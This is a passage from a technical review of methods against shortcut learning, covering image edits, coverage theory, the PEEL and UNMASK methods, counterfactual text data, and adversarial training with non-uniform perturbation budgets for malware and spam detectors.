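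This method reached 92.5% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, about the same as the 92.4% reached by DaC, which recombines parts of existing images. On MetaShift, a collection of everyday photographs grouped by context, the method reached 81.7% and DaC reached 78.3%, with variation of about two points between runs. With the generated images but without the contrastive step, accuracy on Waterbirds fell to 89.6%, below the 91.6% that Yadav and colleagues list for GroupDRO on the original images. Errors by the segmenter or the generator can also damage the object.

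### Directing a robot's attention

Robots that learn from demonstrations can also learn shortcuts from their surroundings. *Look, Focus, Act* (2025) addresses this by imitating the fovea, the small central part of the retina that provides sharp vision. It concentrates a robot's visual input around a point where a person would probably look. This cut the computation for vision by 94% and made the robot more robust, and performance stayed the same or improved on some tasks.

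Removing peripheral detail could also remove information that the robot needs. *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Pani and Yang, 2026) keeps the full image and trains a model's internal attention to match predicted human gaze. The model turns camera images and written instructions into movements. With this training, its success rate on a set of spatial tasks rose from 85.9% to 95.5%.

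*Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models* (Sun, Zhuang et al., 2026) also leaves the input intact. Annotators mark the relevant objects and the robot in a few frames of a video, and software extends the marks to the other frames. A small network learns to predict these masks, which then guide the robot model's attention during training. After training, the robot model runs without the masks or the small network.

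On five tasks with a real robot arm, adding unfamiliar objects or opening a cabinet door cut the average success rate of an ordinarily trained model from 60% to 27%. With guided attention, the rate fell from 69% to 53%. Each single-task rate comes from only 30 attempts, but guided attention raised the rate on all five tasks, both with and without the changes. The changes added distractions but did not reverse a learned association, so they were a milder test than a shortcut that leads to the wrong answer.

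Unlike corruption, guided attention leaves the pixels marked as irrelevant available to the model. This helps when the annotator has overlooked something useful, but it does not guarantee that the model ignores those pixels.

### When the cue lies on the object

Marking a region doesn't help when the core and spurious features share the same pixels, but sometimes an expert knows a transformation that changes only the spurious features. For example, hospitals stain tissue slides in slightly different colours, and the colour covers both the tumour and everything around it. Gao and colleagues randomly varied the colours of the two stains without changing the shapes of the cells. On slides from a new hospital, this method reached 90.5% accuracy, compared with 75.3% for the best other method they tested.

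No comparably simple edit changes a patient's apparent sex in a chest X-ray without also changing the fluid around the lungs. Müller and Berens therefore benchmark methods that don't edit the image. In their training data, sex matched the diagnosis in 95% of cases, and one test set reversed that link. They also tested the methods on eye scans in which a filter altered fine detail across the whole image, and this alteration had the same 95% link to the diagnosis.

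One method, rebalancing, repeats examples of the rare combinations of diagnosis and shortcut until they are as common as the others. Another splits the network's internal representation into one part for the diagnosis and one for the shortcut, and penalizes statistical dependence between them. The table shows results with the link between diagnosis and shortcut reversed. Each score is the percent chance that the model ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it, so guessing gives 50.

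| Method | Chest X-rays | Eye scans |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 46 | 74 |
| Rebalancing | 84 | 90 |
| Divided representation | 49 | 88 |
| Both | 85 | 98 |

The divided representation in the table uses distance correlation to measure dependence. Another version, which estimated mutual information, reached 85 on X-rays and 97 on eye scans without rebalancing, so the choice of measure mattered a lot.

On X-rays, rebalancing did almost as well as the combined method, but it left more information about the shortcut in the network. A simple classifier could identify the patient's sex from the diagnosis part of the representation 67% of the time after rebalancing, compared with 54% after the combined method and 85% after ERM.

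These methods need a label for the shortcut on every training image, which usually takes less work than drawing an outline. But rebalancing can only repeat combinations of shortcut and class that already exist in the training data, so it also needs some examples that don't follow the usual pairing. Background swapping could create the missing combinations in Waterbirds because the bird and its background occupied different pixels.

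## Incomplete coverage and faulty edits

Background swapping did so well on Waterbirds partly because that benchmark has only one shortcut. Ordinary photographs usually contain several, and a given set of edits changes only some of them. The coverage of a corruption method is the set of spurious features that it varies during training. When coverage is incomplete, making a network rely less on one shortcut can increase its errors from another.

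### Reducing one shortcut can strengthen another

*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduced a data set called UrbanCars to measure this effect. Each image shows a car on a background with another object beside it, and the network must tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In training, the background matches the type of car 95% of the time (an alley for a sedan, a forest road for a truck). The object, such as a stop sign or a cow, also matches 95% of the time, independently of the background, so both fail to match in only one training image in 400.

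ERM reached 97.6% accuracy on images with the same mix as the training data. For each method, the table shows the drop in percentage points from its own accuracy on that mix when one or both shortcuts disagreed with the label.

| Method | Only background disagrees | Only object disagrees | Both disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| GroupDRO with background labels | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
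| GroupDRO with object labels | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| GroupDRO with both labels | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| CutMix | 45.0 | 4.8 | 86.5 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 2.1 | 2.7 | 5.9 |

GroupDRO with labels for only one shortcut more than doubled the loss caused by the other. CutMix, which uses no information about either shortcut, nearly tripled the loss caused by backgrounds.

Methods that infer the shortcut from a network's early mistakes had the same problem, because the network learned the two shortcuts at different times. After one pass through the data, its answers matched the background 83% of the time and the object 61% of the time. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains a network briefly and then gives extra weight to the examples it got wrong. When the brief training lasted one pass, JTT reduced the loss from backgrounds to 8.1 points but raised the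 loss from objects to 13.3. With two passes, the loss was 23.3 points from backgrounds and 5.3 from objects.

Li and colleagues also found an unplanned shortcut in ImageNet, where many training images of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters. Putting a similar watermark on every test image cut a standard network's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%, and all the other models they tested lost accuracy too. Retraining a network's final layer on images with altered textures made it less dependent on texture, but adding the watermark then raised its accuracy on cartons by 36 points instead of 30. That difference is only three images, because ImageNet has 50 test images per class. The trade-off between shortcuts is much clearer in UrbanCars.

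Last Layer Ensemble trains a separate final layer for each type of edit. A small classifier estimates which type of change a test image contains and weights the final layers accordingly. No single layer has to learn from edits that work against each other, but someone still has to list the shortcuts and supply an edit for each.

### What it costs to remove a spurious feature

As the two-feature example showed, ignoring a spurious feature that still predicts the label can lower ordinary accuracy when the core feature is noisy. Khani and Liang (2020) show in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* that accuracy can fall even when the core features completely determine the label and the spurious feature adds no information.

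Their example has two core features, and the quantity to predict is $y = 2z_1 + 2z_2$. The spurious feature is $s = z_1 + \alpha z_2$. The only training example has $z_1 = 1$ and $z_2 = 0$, so $s = 1$ and $y = 2$. Without $s$, the smallest weights that fit this example are 2 on $z_1$ and 0 on $z_2$. With $s$ available, a weight of 1 on $z_1$ and 1 on $s$ fits equally well and has a smaller sum of squares. Since $s$ contains $z_2$, that model predicts

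$$\hat y = z_1 + s = 2z_1 + \alpha z_2 .$$

If $\alpha = 2$, the model that uses the spurious feature is exactly right, and removing the feature makes it worse. If $\alpha = -2$, removing the feature halves the error on $z_2$. The single training example is the same in both cases. Khani and Liang prove that removing the spurious feature can raise or lower the error even if the feature and the label are independent in both training and test data.

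They also show why removing one spurious feature can increase reliance on another. Suppose two spurious features both equal 1 in that training example. The smallest weights that fit it are 2/3 on $z_1$ and on each spurious feature. Removing one spurious feature raises the weight on the other to 1.

In experiments with real data, removing a spurious feature changed overall accuracy only slightly but had large effects on some groups. Khani and Liang trained networks on 1,000 CelebA photographs to recognize whether a celebrity was wearing lipstick, with a label for earrings as an extra input. Removing that label lowered overall accuracy from 83.5% to 82.5%. Accuracy rose from 33.3% to 59.1% for people with earrings and no lipstick, and fell from 95.0% to 84.1% for people with both. The networks could still detect earrings in the photographs, so the experiment measured only the effect of removing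 the label.

Part of this loss of accuracy comes from having little labelled data. In another experiment with pairs of handwritten digits, the difference between the two models shrank as the number of training examples grew from 500 to 50,000. Khani and Liang also reduced the loss by using the model with the spurious feature to label 50,000 extra photographs, then training a model without the feature on those labels as well. On CelebA, this returned overall accuracy to 83.2% and kept accuracy for people with earrings and no lipstick at 58.7%.

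### A rule for partial coverage

Ali Alavi's *Peel, Don't Whack* gives an exact rule for how partial coverage affects each group in a simple linear model. The core feature agrees with the label with probability $p$, and shortcut $j$ agrees with probability $\rho_j$. Once the label is known, the features are independent of each other. A logistic model with unlimited training data then simply adds up the evidence from each feature. The strength of a feature is its log-odds,

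$$s_j = \log\frac{\rho_j}{1-\rho_j},$$

which is 0 for a feature that agrees half the time, 1.39 at 80% and 2.94 at 95%. The core feature's strength $s_c$ uses $p$ in the same way. Covering a shortcut means giving it a random value in every training example, which reduces its strength to zero.

Now consider a group of test examples in which the core feature is correct and some of the shortcuts disagree with the label. The model classifies the group correctly exactly when its margin is positive:

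$$M = s_c + \sum_{\substack{\text{uncovered,}\\ \text{agreeing}}} s_j \;-\sum_{\substack{\text{uncovered,}\\ \text{disagreeing}}} s_j \;>\; 0 .$$

Suppose the core feature has strength 1, shortcut A has strength 1.5 and shortcut B has strength 0.8. These are the margins for every group and every choice of coverage.

| Shortcuts that disagree | Nothing covered | Only B covered | Only A covered | Both covered |
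|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3.3 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| A | 0.3 | −0.5 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| B | 1.7 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| A and B | −1.3 | −0.5 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

Covering only B makes the model misclassify the group in which only A disagrees with the label, because B and the core feature together had outweighed A, and the core feature alone cannot. The lowest margin still improves from −1.3 to −0.5. Covering only A is enough to classify every group correctly.

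The group in which every uncovered shortcut disagrees has the lowest margin, which equals $s_c$ minus the sum of the uncovered strengths. Covering more shortcuts therefore can never lower worst-group accuracy in this model, although it can lower accuracy in other groups. Some shortcuts can safely remain uncovered if the core feature is stronger than all of them together. In *Causally motivated multi-shortcut identification and removal*, Zheng and Makar (2022) had already proposed identifying the relevant shortcuts first and then using them to build a robust model.

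That condition becomes hard to meet when there are many cues. A core feature that is right 95% of the time has a strength of 2.94, and a shortcut that agrees with the label 55% of the time has a strength of 0.20. But 15 such shortcuts outweigh the core feature if they all disagree with the label. This would rarely happen by chance if the shortcuts varied independently, but a change of camera or hospital might cause it.

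The same rule holds when the core feature and every uncovered shortcut always agree with the label in the training data and the model has converged to the max-margin solution. A feature's strength is then the square of its size in the input, so a large, bright shortcut is strong even if the core feature predicts the label equally well.

### Edits that change the core feature

Researchers use a validator, often another model, to reject edits that change the true label. A false accept is an edit that passes this check even though it changed the core feature. The example keeps its old label, so training on it teaches the network to rely less on the core feature.

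If a share $\delta$ of the edited training examples are false accepts, the core feature agrees with the label with probability $p - \delta(2p-1)$ instead of $p$. Let $R_U$ be the total strength of the uncovered shortcuts and let $\sigma$ be the sigmoid function, which turns log-odds back into a probability. Every group stays correct as long as $\delta$ is below

$$\delta^* = \frac{p - \sigma(R_U)}{2p-1}.$$

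With $p = 0.95$ and full coverage, $R_U = 0$ and the tolerance is $(0.95 - 0.5)/0.9 = 0.5$. With one uncovered shortcut that agrees with the label 80% of the time, the tolerance falls to $(0.95 - 0.8)/0.9$, or about 0.17. With two such shortcuts it is about 0.01, and with three the worst group is wrong even if every edit is perfect. Incomplete coverage therefore makes the validator's mistakes much more harmful.

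Unequal classes lower the tolerance further, because the model also learns to favour the more common class. With full coverage and an almost perfect core feature, the tolerance falls to the rarer class's share of the training data. If 21% of the training images show waterbirds, the tolerance is 21%, compared with 50% for equal classes.

A single false accept can ruin the max-margin solution when the training data contain no exceptions to an uncovered shortcut. Suppose the edits vary the background, but a watermark matches the label in every training image. One faulty edit replaces a waterbird with a landbird but keeps the waterbird's watermark and label. A network that ignores backgrounds and fits this example must also classify any genuine landbird with that watermark as a waterbird. In a simulation with 1,000 training points, one false accept reduced worst-group accuracy to zero after 873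 steps of gradient descent, when the model first fitted it. A penalty on large weights restored some tolerance to false accepts. In the theory, a single genuine exception to the shortcut gives the core feature some weight again.

### Testing the rule on networks

Alavi tested these predictions on photographs of cats and dogs with four planted shortcuts: a patch in the corner, a colour tint, a border and a faint grating. Each agreed with the label 95% of the time. Among 8,000 training images, the expected number in which all four disagree with the label is only 0.05, so in practice the training set has no examples of this worst group.

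An ERM network scored 99.2% on ordinary test images and 0.0% on its worst group. With all four shortcuts covered, worst-group accuracy rose to 70.9%, close to the roughly 73% a network could achieve from the animals alone. GroupDRO, with almost no examples of the worst groups, reached only 34.4%.

The experiment tested every possible set of covered shortcuts. Covering one more shortcut always raised the worst group's margin. Most of the changes in individual groups were statistically significant, and 97.6% of those went in the direction the rule predicts. In groups where the newly covered shortcut agreed with the label and an uncovered one disagreed, accuracy fell by an average of 32.7 points.

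One failed prediction was that groups in which only covered shortcuts disagree would not change when another shortcut was covered. They lost an average of 8.5 points. Some of these images showed animals that the network could not recognize well, and an uncovered shortcut had been providing the right answer. The rule for groups assumes that the core feature is always correct, which is too optimistic for a weak network.

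Coverage also did not transfer to other shortcuts. In a version with eight planted shortcuts, covering four reduced accuracy by 42.4 points on groups in which only the uncovered ones disagreed. Of these 15 groups, 11 became significantly worse and none improved. Training the network to ignore a patch and a tint evidently did not make it ignore unfamiliar additions in general.

The effect was smaller in a variant of Waterbirds that used real photographs and a network pretrained on ImageNet. The background agreed with the label in 95% of images and a semi-transparent watermark agreed in 90%. Worst-group accuracy was 66.5% for ERM, 85.8% with only the watermark covered, 93.4% with only the background covered and 98.2% with both covered. Covering the background still reduced accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images in which only the watermark disagreed with the label, but most users would accept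 that trade-off.

False accepts did more damage. With only the background covered, deliberately making 5% of the edits false accepts cut worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%. The original predictions of the tolerable rate of false accepts were too high, at 10% with only the background covered and 50% with both covered. Alavi then derived a correction for unequal classes, which lowers the predictions to 3% and 21% and matches where accuracy began to collapse. The corrected theory therefore explains this result but did not predict it. On the cat and dog images, accuracy declined gradually as false accepts increased, without the sharp threshold of the linear model.

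### Choosing edits by their effect on the output

PEEL, the method proposed in the same paper, chooses which shortcuts to cover by measuring how much each edit changes the model's output. Its importance score is the average absolute change in the logit, the number the model turns into a probability. In the linear model, giving shortcut $j$ a random value reverses it half the time, and each reversal changes the logit by $2s_j$. The average change is therefore $s_j$, so ranking edits by this score ranks the shortcuts by strength. In the example above, A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.8, so PEEL covers A first.

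PEEL works in rounds.

1. It applies each candidate type of edit to held-out images and discards those the validator rejects.
2. It compares the change in the logit with the change from harmless edits, such as flipping or cropping the image.
3. It checks a random sample from each type of edit that has a larger effect, and drops any type with too many false accepts.
4. It retrains the network on images edited in the remaining ways, with an extra penalty if an edit changes the network's predictions.

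The rounds end when no new type of edit has a larger effect than the harmless ones.

The check in step 3 distinguishes shortcuts from core features, which ranking by effect cannot do because changing a core feature, such as the bird, should also change the output. In the photograph experiment, PEEL flagged background changes, watermark changes and an edit that replaced the bird with one of the other class. All 50 sampled bird replacements had changed the true label, so PEEL rejected that type of edit and reached 98.2% worst-group accuracy. Without the check, it trained on the bird replacements too and reached only 85.6%. The check used information about how the images had been made. A user with ordinary photographs would need human judgement or another model instead.

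Measuring the logit also helps with redundant shortcuts, which a test that changes one feature at a time tends to miss. With eight planted shortcuts, changing one rarely changed the network's answer, because the other seven still supported it. A search for edits that changed the answer found no shortcuts in three of five runs. The logit still moved slightly with each change, and PEEL used those movements to find all eight shortcuts and reach 71.2% worst-group accuracy. This is encouraging for images with redundant cues, but someone still has to supply an edit for each cue. A camera's traces can also appear in far more than eight pixels.

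PEEL can also give a limited guarantee for the trained model. Suppose accepted edits of one type change the model's prediction at a rate $\Gamma$ and at most a share $\bar\delta$ of them are false accepts. If the accepted valid edits are representative of the data, the error rate after a valid edit is at most the ordinary error rate plus

$$\frac{\Gamma}{1-\bar\delta}.$$

With $\Gamma = 5\%$ and $\bar\delta = 10\%$, the increase is at most 5.6 percentage points. The full bound adds margins for sampling error and uses the edit type with the largest result. On the bird photographs, it gave upper limits of 7.8% to 8.9%, while the measured error was below 2%. The guarantee covers only single edits of the types tested, not unknown shortcuts or combinations of edits.

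### Exact edits and generated edits

Most of these results depend on edits that reverse how the data were made. Unlike ordinary photographs, the images in Waterbirds and UrbanCars were made by pasting objects onto backgrounds, so a program can cut out the main object and replace everything behind it exactly.

A second version of the method is meant to work without a list of suspected shortcuts. One model describes images that the classifier gets wrong and images that it gets right with high confidence. A language model turns the differences into hypotheses, such as "water in the background", and the method tests each one by editing images. For the edits, it either matches a hypothesis to an exact edit from a library built for the benchmark or uses an image generator. The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent, and its last column gives the best result among three methods that use group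 labels. Spawrious is a collection of computer-generated dog pictures with misleading locations.

| Data set | ERM | Exact edits | Generated edits | Best with group labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds with watermarks | 66.5 | 98.0 | 78.9 | 89.6 |
| Waterbirds | 74.1 | 93.5 | 80.0 | 92.2 |
| UrbanCars | 20.0 | 94.1 | 72.0 | 86.9 |
| CelebA | 44.8 | Not available | 42.8 | 89.9 |
| Spawrious, one location per breed | 55.1 | Not available | 73.2 | 80.1 |
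| Spawrious, shared locations | 34.1 | Not available | 46.5 | 44.1 |

Generated edits beat ERM on five of the six data sets, but they fell 13 to 22 points short of exact edits wherever both were available. The main problem was that only 14% to 43% of the accepted edits changed the background to the other type, so most of them left the shortcut intact. Damage to the object was rare, occurring in at most 0.3% of edits where the true outlines were known. A validator that checks only whether the object survived will accept an edit that does almost nothing, and training then has less coverage than you would expect from the list of edits.

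On CelebA, the method correctly identified gender as the shortcut, but in two of three runs no usable edit passed the checks. In the third, the checks rejected the gender edit and kept one for beards. Identifying the shortcut was easier than changing a person's apparent gender without changing anything else in the photograph.

Alavi also trained a network to generate the edits. It learned to paint over the object, and the validator, a version of CLIP, accepted 79% to 92% of those edits. This approach never improved on ERM by more than the variation between runs. Searching for the edits that most change the model's output tends to produce edits to the core feature, so the validator must reject such edits very reliably.

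### Counterfactual edits to text

In text, researchers have often edited the core feature on purpose. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) asked people to change an example's label by editing as few words as possible. For instance, replacing "wonderful" with "dreadful" in a review might change its label from positive to negative. Every unchanged word then appears once with each label, so it no longer predicts either. Like corruption, this weakens spurious features without anyone having to list them, but it is not corruption in the strict sense because the label changes.

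The edits also show which words people consider relevant. Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, found that adding noise to the edited words hurt a model more than adding noise to other words. They suggest using this to test an importance score. If the high-scoring words determine the label, adding noise to them should hurt performance, while adding noise to the remaining words should improve relative performance on texts from other sources.

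Counterfactual editing has its own coverage problem, because editors may not change every core feature. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) gives the example of a sentence saying that a lady's two children are eating a pizza, which implies the statement "the two children are eating something". An editor can make the statement false by changing "eating" to "drinking" or "two" to "three". If every editor changes the verb, the number appears equally often with both labels, so the model learns to ignore this core feature as if it were spurious.

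They prove a version of this for a linear model in which the core features' combined signal has a squared size of 1, as does the spurious features', and every feature has unit variance. If the edited core features account for less than about 0.767 of the core signal's squared size, training with counterfactual edits leaves the model further from the ideal robust model than training without them.

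Experiments on sentence pairs supported this. Joshi and He trained the language model RoBERTa on either 1,400 ordinary examples or 1,400 examples made up of pairs that differed by one kind of edit. The table shows percent accuracy on three kinds of edited test sentences.

| Training data | Inserted words | Replaced words | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples | 74.9 | 75.2 | 69.3 |
| Pairs with inserted words | 79.3 | 67.8 | 55.0 |
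| Pairs with replaced words | 68.6 | 79.7 | 66.0 |

Training on one kind of edit improved accuracy on test sentences edited the same way and reduced it on the others. The pattern was weaker for a data set of yes-or-no questions, where training on replaced words improved accuracy for every kind of edit. Including more kinds of edits improved accuracy on sentences from a different source, even with the same number of training examples. Collecting more edits was less useful. Beyond about 2,000 sentence pairs, ordinary examples worked better than counterfactual ones, probably because editors kept making the same few kinds of changes.

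The edits also strengthened a known shortcut, the link between negation and contradiction, because people often added "not" to make a statement contradict the original sentence. On test examples where a statement contained a negative word but was not a contradiction, accuracy was 63.3% after training on ordinary examples and 55.7% after training on edited ones.

### Matching pairs that differ only in spurious features

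A model can also learn what to ignore from pairs of inputs. If a patient is X-rayed on two machines, the correct diagnosis is the same for both images, and any difference between them is irrelevant. Bai, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *From Invariant Representations to Invariant Data*, train a model on ordinary examples while requiring it to give the same output for both inputs in every such pair, so nobody has to identify how the machines differ.

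For a linear model with weights $\theta$, the requirement for pair $j$ is

$$\theta^\top \delta_j = 0,\qquad \delta_j = x_j - x'_j .$$

Each clean pair stops the model from responding to one direction of change in the input, so 20 spurious dimensions require 20 pairs with independent differences. In a simulation of that size, 20 clean pairs were enough for the model to do as well as one trained on the test domain. One pair can handle many redundant cues if they always change together. For example, if a new scanner shifts a hundred copies of a cue by the same amount, one pair stops a linear model from responding to that shift. But if the copies can also change separately, the model may still respond to those changes, and blocking them all takes a hundred independent pairs.

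Real pairs also differ in irrelevant ways, such as the patient's posture, and sometimes in core features. With enough noisy pairs, the differences would point in every direction, and a model that had to ignore them all would have nothing left to use. Bai and colleagues therefore collect the differences in a matrix, use a singular value decomposition to find the $r$ directions in which the pairs differ most, and require the model to ignore only those.

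For logistic regression, they prove that the loss in a new domain is at most the training loss plus

$$\|\theta\|\left(\frac{2\sqrt{\lambda_1}}{\sigma_s-\sigma_{s+1}}\,\|\varepsilon\| + \sqrt{\lambda_{s+1}}\right),$$

provided the noise is small enough and the clean differences span all the spurious directions. Here $\varepsilon$ is the noise in the pairs, and $s$ is $r$ or the number of spurious directions, whichever is smaller. The singular values $\sigma_s$ and $\sigma_{s+1}$ describe how clearly the clean differences separate the chosen directions from the rest. The values $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_{s+1}$ measure how far the new domain has moved along its largest direction of change and along the next one after the first $s$.

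The first term in the brackets comes from faulty pairs and the second from incomplete coverage. If $r$ is small, some spurious directions remain uncovered. A large enough $r$ removes the second term but can also force the model to ignore useful features, which raises the training loss.

Bai and colleagues tested this by training only a linear classifier on top of CLIP features. On digits whose colour misleads the classifier at test time, accuracy rose from 9.3% with ERM to 69.3%, close to the best possible 75%. On a version of Waterbirds with 240 pairs, worst-group accuracy rose from 78.1% to 81.2%.

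Worst-group accuracy depended heavily on the quality of the pairs. It fell to 52.1% when the method paired each Waterbirds image with its nearest neighbour instead, and to 26.9% with random pairs, both far below ERM. A pair that shows two different birds forces the classifier to ignore part of what distinguishes them, much as a false accept does.

### Using edits only as a test

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) uses edits to identify which shortcuts a text classifier relies on, but does not train the classifier on the edited text. A language model proposes surface patterns and writes each one as a short program that returns true or false for any text. One pattern might be that a statement contains the word "never". In MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs, the odds that a statement contradicts its partner are 2.86 times as high when the statement contains that word.

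UNMASK keeps a pattern if its link to a label is statistically significant in one part of the data and again in another. It then checks whether the model predicts that label unusually often on examples that contain the pattern but for which that label is wrong. For the patterns that pass, one language model rewrites examples to remove the pattern without changing the meaning. The short program confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second language model checks whether the meaning is unchanged. If the model's probability for the associated label falls significantly after these edits, UNMASK classifies the model as relying on the pattern.

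These steps give each pattern two separate importance scores, one for its statistical link to the label and one for the model's reliance on it. Of ten patterns found in MNLI, the BERT model relied on nine and RoBERTa on six, although both had trained on the same data. In reviews labelled by sentiment, UNMASK found patterns that correlated with the label but none that the model used, and correcting for the correlated patterns did not help.

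UNMASK then runs the programs for the confirmed patterns on the training set, divides the examples into groups by pattern and label, and retrains the model's final layer on equal numbers from each group. This improved accuracy by up to 12.6 points on HANS, a test in which two sentences share most of their words but one often does not follow from the other. On a large collection of online comments labelled for toxicity, worst-group accuracy was 70.1%, the same as with hand-labelled groups.

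A false accept does less harm here than in PEEL, because it distorts the measurement of one pattern without adding a wrong label to the training data. But retraining on groups, like rebalancing, needs some real examples that break each pattern. The search also covers only patterns that fit in a short program, so it could miss a shortcut such as a writer's general tone.

Selecting shortcuts carefully may not always be worthwhile for text. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, a model trained on sentence pairs reached 59.0% on HANS with ERM and 62.4% when PEEL chose which kinds of rewriting to use. Training on all 12 kinds gave 64.7%.

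## Perturbations sized to what an attacker can change

In the methods described so far, whoever trains the model chooses the edits. Malware, fraud and spam detectors also face attackers, who choose the most damaging edits they can make. Some attackers delete features, which is the attack Globerson and Roweis prepared their linear classifier for. Most change feature values instead, and some values are much easier to change than others. A malware writer can add padding bytes freely but has to keep the instructions that do the harm. A spammer can freely post less often but has to pay for extra followers. Adversarial training can account for these differences by allowing larger changes to features that are easier to change.

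### A budget that differs between features

Ordinary adversarial training allows any perturbation $\delta$ with $\|\delta\| \le \epsilon$, so a change of a given size uses the same share of the budget whichever feature it affects. That is reasonable for images, where every input is the brightness of a pixel. A credit application contains an age, an income and a number of dependants, which have different units and vary together. Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations*, therefore use the limit

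$$\|\Omega\delta\|_p \le \epsilon ,$$

where the matrix $\Omega$ determines how much of the budget each change uses. The number $p$ selects a measure of size, and $p = 2$ gives ordinary length. Training looks for the most harmful $\delta$ by projected gradient descent (PGD) and multiplies it by $\epsilon/\|\Omega\delta\|$ whenever it exceeds the budget. Erdemir and colleagues perturb only examples of the class that an attacker would want to disguise, such as malicious files, and leave 10% of those intact to protect ordinary accuracy.

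They tried four kinds of $\Omega$.

| Basis of the budget | What it measures | What can change most |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | How strongly each feature alone correlates with the label | Features that predict the label well |
| Shapley values | How much each feature contributes to a trained model's output | Features the model relies on |
| Covariance | How the features vary together | Combinations of changes that are common in the data |
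| Mask | Whether an attacker can change the feature | Changeable features, while the rest stay fixed |

A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that feature's value is revealed, across all possible orders of revealing the features one at a time.

The first two rules make $\Omega$ diagonal, so feature $i$ can change by up to $\epsilon/\Omega_{ii}$ if no other feature changes. Suppose two features have correlations of 0.6 and 0.2 with the label. The correlation rule inverts these to get 1.67 and 5, then divides both by 5.27, the length of the vector they form. The diagonal entries of $\Omega$ are then 0.32 and 0.95. With $\epsilon = 1$, the first feature can change by up to 3.2 and the second by up to 1.1.

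The covariance rule sets $\Omega^\top\Omega = \Sigma^{-1}$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the features. If two features have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, this budget lets them move together 4.4 times as far as in opposite directions. The features of an attacker's file therefore stay related in roughly the same way as those of a real file. Erdemir and colleagues calculated $\Sigma$ either from all the training data or only from the harmless class, which the attacker is trying to imitate.

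### Why important features get the largest changes

GCA, the graph method, corrupts important attributes least because its network has to recognize the same node in two damaged copies of the graph. In adversarial training, the corruption imitates an attacker trying to reverse the model's answer. The attacker gains most by changing the features the model relies on, so training has to prepare the model for changes to those features. For the same reason, the correlation rule is the opposite of Dekel and colleagues' rule, which made informative pixels the hardest to delete.

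The correlation rule handles strong shortcuts better than GCA's rule. In the citation example, GCA never masked the publisher's name, whereas a budget based on correlation would allow large changes to the name because it predicts the training labels well. But a good core feature also predicts the labels well, so the budget allows large changes to that too. If no attacker can change the core feature, training with this budget reduces accuracy without adding useful protection. The mask avoids this problem because it is based on what an attacker can change rather than on how well a feature predicts the labels.

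### Results on malware, spam and credit data

The clearest gain in 2021 was in detecting malicious PDF files, which Erdemir and colleagues described by 135 features. The EvadeML attack adds, removes and swaps objects inside a file. A network with standard training detected 11.1% of the attacked files. Adversarial training with a uniform budget raised this to 87.4%, and a non-uniform budget based on the covariance of harmless files raised it to 92.9%. Most of the improvement came from adversarial training, but the non-uniform budget removed 44% of the remaining failures. Ordinary accuracy fell from 99.5% to 97.6% with the uniform budget and 97.8% with the non-uniform one.

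For Windows malware, Erdemir and colleagues used a public data set with 2,381 features per file and 600,000 labelled training files. The attacks added bytes to real malicious programs, in one case text from a Microsoft licence agreement. These additions affected only three groups of features, which determined the mask. The table shows the percentage of attacked files that each network detected. Its columns give the average size of the training perturbations, which the researchers matched across methods. The network with standard training detected 73%.

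| Basis of the budget | Size 0.1 | Size 6.7 | Size 18 | Size 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 82.7 | 86.3 | 90.2 | 88.4 |
| Correlation | 85.3 | 88.2 | 90.5 | 89.7 |
| Shapley values | 85.2 | 88.3 | 90.5 | 89.5 |
| Covariance, all files | 85.0 | 87.7 | 90.5 | 88.6 |
| Covariance, harmless files | 85.4 | 89.0 | 90.7 | 89.0 |
| Mask | 85.3 | 92.0 | 94.8 | 95.8 |

The budgets calculated from data beat the uniform one by less than three points, and the difference nearly disappeared at size 18. Results with the mask kept improving as the perturbations grew. Knowing which features an attacker could change helped more than any estimate of their importance, though using the mask lowered ordinary accuracy by about one point compared with standard training. The mask also matched the attacks used in the test, an advantage a defender might not have.

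The spam data described Twitter accounts by 31 numbers, such as followers and posts per day. Standard training stopped 17.5% of attacks. With perturbations of average size 0.3, training with a uniform budget stopped 58.3% and training with a covariance budget stopped 69.4%. At size 0.7, the uniform budget stopped 89.6%. The budget based on the covariance of legitimate accounts stopped 89.1%, and the other non-uniform budgets stopped slightly more than the uniform one. The best result, 93.3%, came from the covariance of all accounts at size 1, but this lowered accuracy without attacks from 94.6% to 89.7%. That loss might be too large for a service where attacks are rare.

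Non-uniform training also protected better against attacks with a uniform budget, where one would expect uniform training to do best. For example, after training at size 0.3, the non-uniform model stopped 61.8% of PGD attacks of size 0.5, compared with 30.5% for the uniform model. A non-uniform budget can still produce some unusually large perturbations when the average size is matched. When Erdemir and colleagues also limited the ordinary length of every perturbation, the non-uniform model stopped 47.9% of the attacks, so a little over half of its advantage remained.

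They also calculated certificates, which are proofs that no perturbation within a given budget changes the model's answer for a particular input. One method computes a lower bound on the model's margin over all allowed perturbations. If the bound is positive, the input is certified. With a uniform budget, this method certified 34.7% of 1,000 spam accounts after uniform training and 43.0% after non-uniform training. With a covariance budget, the figures were 80.2% and 81.3%. The two budgets allow different attacks, so the higher percentages for the covariance budget don't show that its certificates are better. The difference between the models was larger with a second method, which takes a vote over noisy copies of an input. With noise shaped by the covariance of legitimate accounts, it certified 66.5% after uniform training and 90.1% after non-uniform training.
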